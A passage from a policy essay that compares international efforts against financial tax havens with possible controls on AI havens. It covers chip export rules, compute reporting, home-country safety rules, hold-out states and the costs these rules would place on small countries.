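Cloud services are closer to banking. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on AI systems in use, describes how large providers already limit access by customer and region, and how Anthropic can slow, suspend or end a customer's service. But a laboratory that owns its chips doesn't need a cloud provider. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* makes this its main criticism of the banking analogy, because financial rules work through institutions, while a company computing on its own premises uses no intermediary.

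Supplier pressure could fail first against the country where it matters most, because the great power can ignore the suppliers once it makes good chips itself. Researchers disagree about how close China is to doing so. Some cited in the same survey think Chinese chipmaking is generations behind in key areas, while others think Chinese chips are approaching recent Western designs. The survey also cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the growth of the rival's own industry.

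### Reports to the laboratory's home country

Automatic exchange of bank account information reduced tax evasion because tax offices already had the right to tax the income and lacked only the information. The French tax office, for example, could already tax a French resident's Swiss income once it knew about it. The equivalent for AI would be a yearly report from the haven to an AI laboratory's home government, stating how much computing power the laboratory had used and for what.

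Parts of this system are appearing. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI processor imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The American monthly reports list the buyer, its ultimate parent, the product and the quantity. Washington can therefore learn where American companies keep their chips in Malaysia without asking the Malaysian government. The reports do not cover how the companies use the chips.

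A tax office can learn most of what it needs from a bank balance, but a regulator can't tell from a computing total whether a model is dangerous. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, analysts can currently distinguish a model's training from its everyday use by the pattern of computation, but the patterns may converge. Regulators could still use reports of computing use to decide which projects to examine, and they could follow up each report individually because there are far fewer advanced laboratories than foreign bank accounts.

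For the island, the most likely failure is the one that weakened bank reporting. The laboratory could rent the chips through a new company registered in another country, and the report would go to the wrong government. The American rule is meant to prevent this by tracing ownership to the ultimate parent. In effect, the United States expects foreign data centres to find out who owns their customers, although it has stopped requiring American companies to report their own owners.

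Reports would not restrain a great power that is itself an AI haven, because its own government would receive them. It could agree to exchange reports with a rival, but a report detailed enough for the rival to judge whether a training run was safe might also help the rival copy it, a risk that is much smaller with bank data.

### Rules that follow the laboratory abroad

The minimum tax did not depend on havens' cooperation, because France could tax a French parent company under French law. A government could likewise require its own laboratories to meet the same safety rules wherever they train their models.

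Suppose safety tests delay a new model by three months, and each month is worth $500 million to the laboratory. The laboratory would gain $1.5 billion by moving to an island that requires no tests, but it would gain nothing if its home government required the tests wherever it trained. The island would then have no reason to stay lax. It might run recognised tests itself and charge a fee, much as Bermuda now collects a tax that France would otherwise collect.

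A charge would be less reliable than a rule. On 20 November 2026 President Trump said that American technology companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centres in other countries. He gave no details and had not yet told his officials, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies*. Such a tax would fall equally on a carefully run data centre in Norway and a carelessly run one on the island. It might also be too low to deter the laboratory. If the laboratory paid 10 per cent on a $5 billion data centre, it would lose $500 million and still come out $1 billion ahead.

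The laboratory could try to escape the rule by moving its headquarters to the island. In tax, the undertaxed profits rule deals with this move, because a multinational usually still has factories in countries that apply that rule. A laboratory may have no factories, but it usually has customers, so the countries where it sells could regulate the model, as the EU does.

The most likely failure is that the home country never applies the rule. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that governments use AI rules to promote their national interests and that companies try to capture the rules. He expects countries with similar interests to form clubs, but sees strong obstacles to wider agreement. A government that fears falling behind a rival has little reason to bind its laboratories abroad if the rival does not do the same. The rule also cannot restrain a great power's laboratories at home,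 because it applies only to laboratories that operate abroad.

### Projects that need no foreign market

Every financial haven depends on access to other countries' markets. Nauru's shell banks were worthless once no one in New York would deal with them. But an AI project might need foreign chips at the start and nothing from abroad afterwards. If a government or a very rich backer paid for it, the project could use its model for research or weapons and never sell anything abroad, so import bans and sales rules would not affect it.

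A trained model is also a file, which staff could copy and carry to another country, whereas a deposit in a haven keeps its value only if other banks accept transfers from the haven. The most advanced models can be up to terabytes in size, which may make theft easier to notice, according to research cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

Most laboratories depend on outsiders for money and sales. Arnold Platz, who runs a Hungarian technology-recycling firm, told Sunnucks that "the capital, the chips and the customers" are in the United States. The financial tools could therefore work fairly well even on a commercial laboratory on the island. They would be weakest against government-funded projects, including military ones.

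### Thirty-eight hosts out of forty

Suppose each of 40 countries shelters profits, costing other governments €1 billion a year in tax, and hosts one AI project. Each project has a 1 per cent chance per year, independent of the others, of causing a disaster that nobody can contain. The large countries persuade 38 of the 40 to stop both sheltering profits and hosting AI projects. The business in those 38 either ends or, as the hold-out model suggests, partly moves to the two that refused.

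| | All 40 stay open | 38 stop, nothing moves | 38 stop, half the business moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax lost per year | €40 billion | €2 billion | €21 billion |
| Chance of disaster in one year | 33% | 2% | 19% |
| Chance of disaster over 20 years | Over 99% | 33% | 99% |

A finance minister would be pleased to recover €19 billion a year, even if half the business moved, and could pursue the rest later or make up for it in a later budget. Applied to AI projects, the same agreement would leave a 19 per cent chance each year of a disaster that no government could undo. Even if no projects moved, the two remaining ones would carry as much risk over 20 years as all 40 did in one.

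The 1 per cent figure is invented, and readers who think the true figure is close to zero will see little difference between the two cases. If AI mainly caused limited harms, such as more convincing fraud, the damage would add up much as lost tax does, and 38 out of 40 would be a success. Cutting the yearly risk from 33 to 2 per cent would also be a great achievement, because it would give researchers time to make the technology safer. Much also depends on which two countries refuse, since two great powers might run most of the dangerous projects, while two islands without chips would hardly matter.

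### Slow lists and powerful exceptions

FATF pressure takes years to change a country's behaviour. Even Côte d'Ivoire, which made good progress, spent two years on the grey list. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, notes that many countries leave the list within five years.

Those delays matter much more for AI. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train at the start of a three-year review would take less than 4 × 10²³ by the end, so the limits in the country's action plan could be out of date before the country completed it.

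Large powers also exempt themselves. The United States stayed out of the standard for exchanging bank data and won an exemption from the minimum tax. Its chip rule also exempts American buyers in the five named countries. The tax exemption costs other governments revenue. A similar exemption from AI rules could cover many of the world's most advanced systems.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. By these estimates, an agreement between the two countries would at first achieve more than pressure on every small host. Small hosts would become important later, as their developers caught up. Pressure on financial havens mostly came in the opposite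 order, reaching islands long before Switzerland or Delaware.

Microsoft's *Global Governance*, a collection of case studies, concludes that it is more useful to ask which functions AI governance needs than which institution it should copy. This suggests using different tools for different functions. Supplier pressure could work quickly on a host that needs new chips, and a home-country rule could remove the reason to move there. A FATF-style review would be too slow to stop a dangerous project, but it could help countries build competent regulators.

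### What small states would pay

The November rule shows how little say a small state might have. The five named countries had no vote on it, and the US commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or a White House adviser. The rule took effect three days after its release, and the public can comment for 60 days afterwards. Data centres already renting large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. FATF's slow procedure would be a weakness against a dangerous project, but it gives a country time to correct mistakes and make its case.

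Morrison Foerster adds that the rule makes disputable claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. Operators may therefore face trouble over contracts they thought were lawful.

The rule also favours foreign investors over local ones. Google's suppliers can ship chips to its data centres in Malaysia without a licence if they report the shipments, while a Malaysian cloud company has to wait for its supplier to get one. Malaysia may end up with data centres and rent but little industry of its own. Friendly countries can lose business too. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers of advanced chips face immediate disruption unless they already have American approval.

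Suppose the island earns $20 million a year from its two data centres. A one-year licensing delay would cost it $20 million. Ten AI inspectors at $300,000 each would cost another $3 million a year, which it could pay from its earnings. A neighbour that hosts no data centres, but whose hospitals rely on foreign AI services, might need the same inspectors to keep its access, and would have to pay the $3 million a year without any data-centre income.

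Rules against AI havens could burden some countries much as FATF's standards burden poor countries with little foreign business. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) says future rules might limit access to powerful AI in countries that govern it badly. Researchers cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* use the term "Compute Desert" for countries with few prospects of influencing AI through control of computing. These countries would have to follow the rules without that means of influencing them.

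Some hosts may profit from strict rules. In The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026), the business scholar Chiara Spina suggests that the United Arab Emirates could compete by offering data centres that "proved to be extremely safe". In November the country joined eight other partners of the United States in pledging to safeguard sensitive AI technology. Holland & Knight reports that chips sent there still need an American licence unless the deal involves only pre-approved parties. The country is also planning an AI campus expected to cost more than $30 billion, which is more money than most small states have to bargain with.

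### Ways to reduce the cost

The inspectors that Trager and colleagues would lend to governments could replace a small state's own specialists. Countries without large data centres might not need a regulator at all, as long as they admitted the inspectors when asked. Trager and colleagues also recommend exploring a registry that gives each specialised chip a unique number. If it worked, it would show which countries had too few chips to need a regulator.

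United Nations University proposes that countries recognise one another's core safety standards and base their laws on shared technical standards, so that states with few officials need not write complex rules. If France had tested a laboratory's model, for example, a small island state could accept the result. This would save the island money, but it would work only if the French testers did their jobs properly. They might not, since company-formation agents in rich countries were often careless even though rules existed.

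Narrower penalties would also help. The American rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. An AI regime could similarly withhold large shipments of chips from an island that sheltered a dangerous project, without restricting its hospitals' software. This penalty would be milder than the 2003 proposal to cut off every financial institution in Nauru, but it would also put less pressure on the government, which might matter if the project were close to succeeding.

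Small states may accept strict controls more readily if no single country holds them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Petrie and colleagues to require approval for certain training runs from all or most of a defined group of governments. If the group included small states, they would have some protection against one power shutting down their data centres. Requiring unanimous approval, however, would let any one member block a safe project.

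Paying potential hosts to stay out of dangerous AI work would probably cost least before they depend on the income from it. An island with no data centres has no local industry to lobby against an agreement, unlike the financial havens, which have bankers and trust lawyers. Malaysia already has more to lose, since it is due to receive $15 billion of investment from Alphabet.
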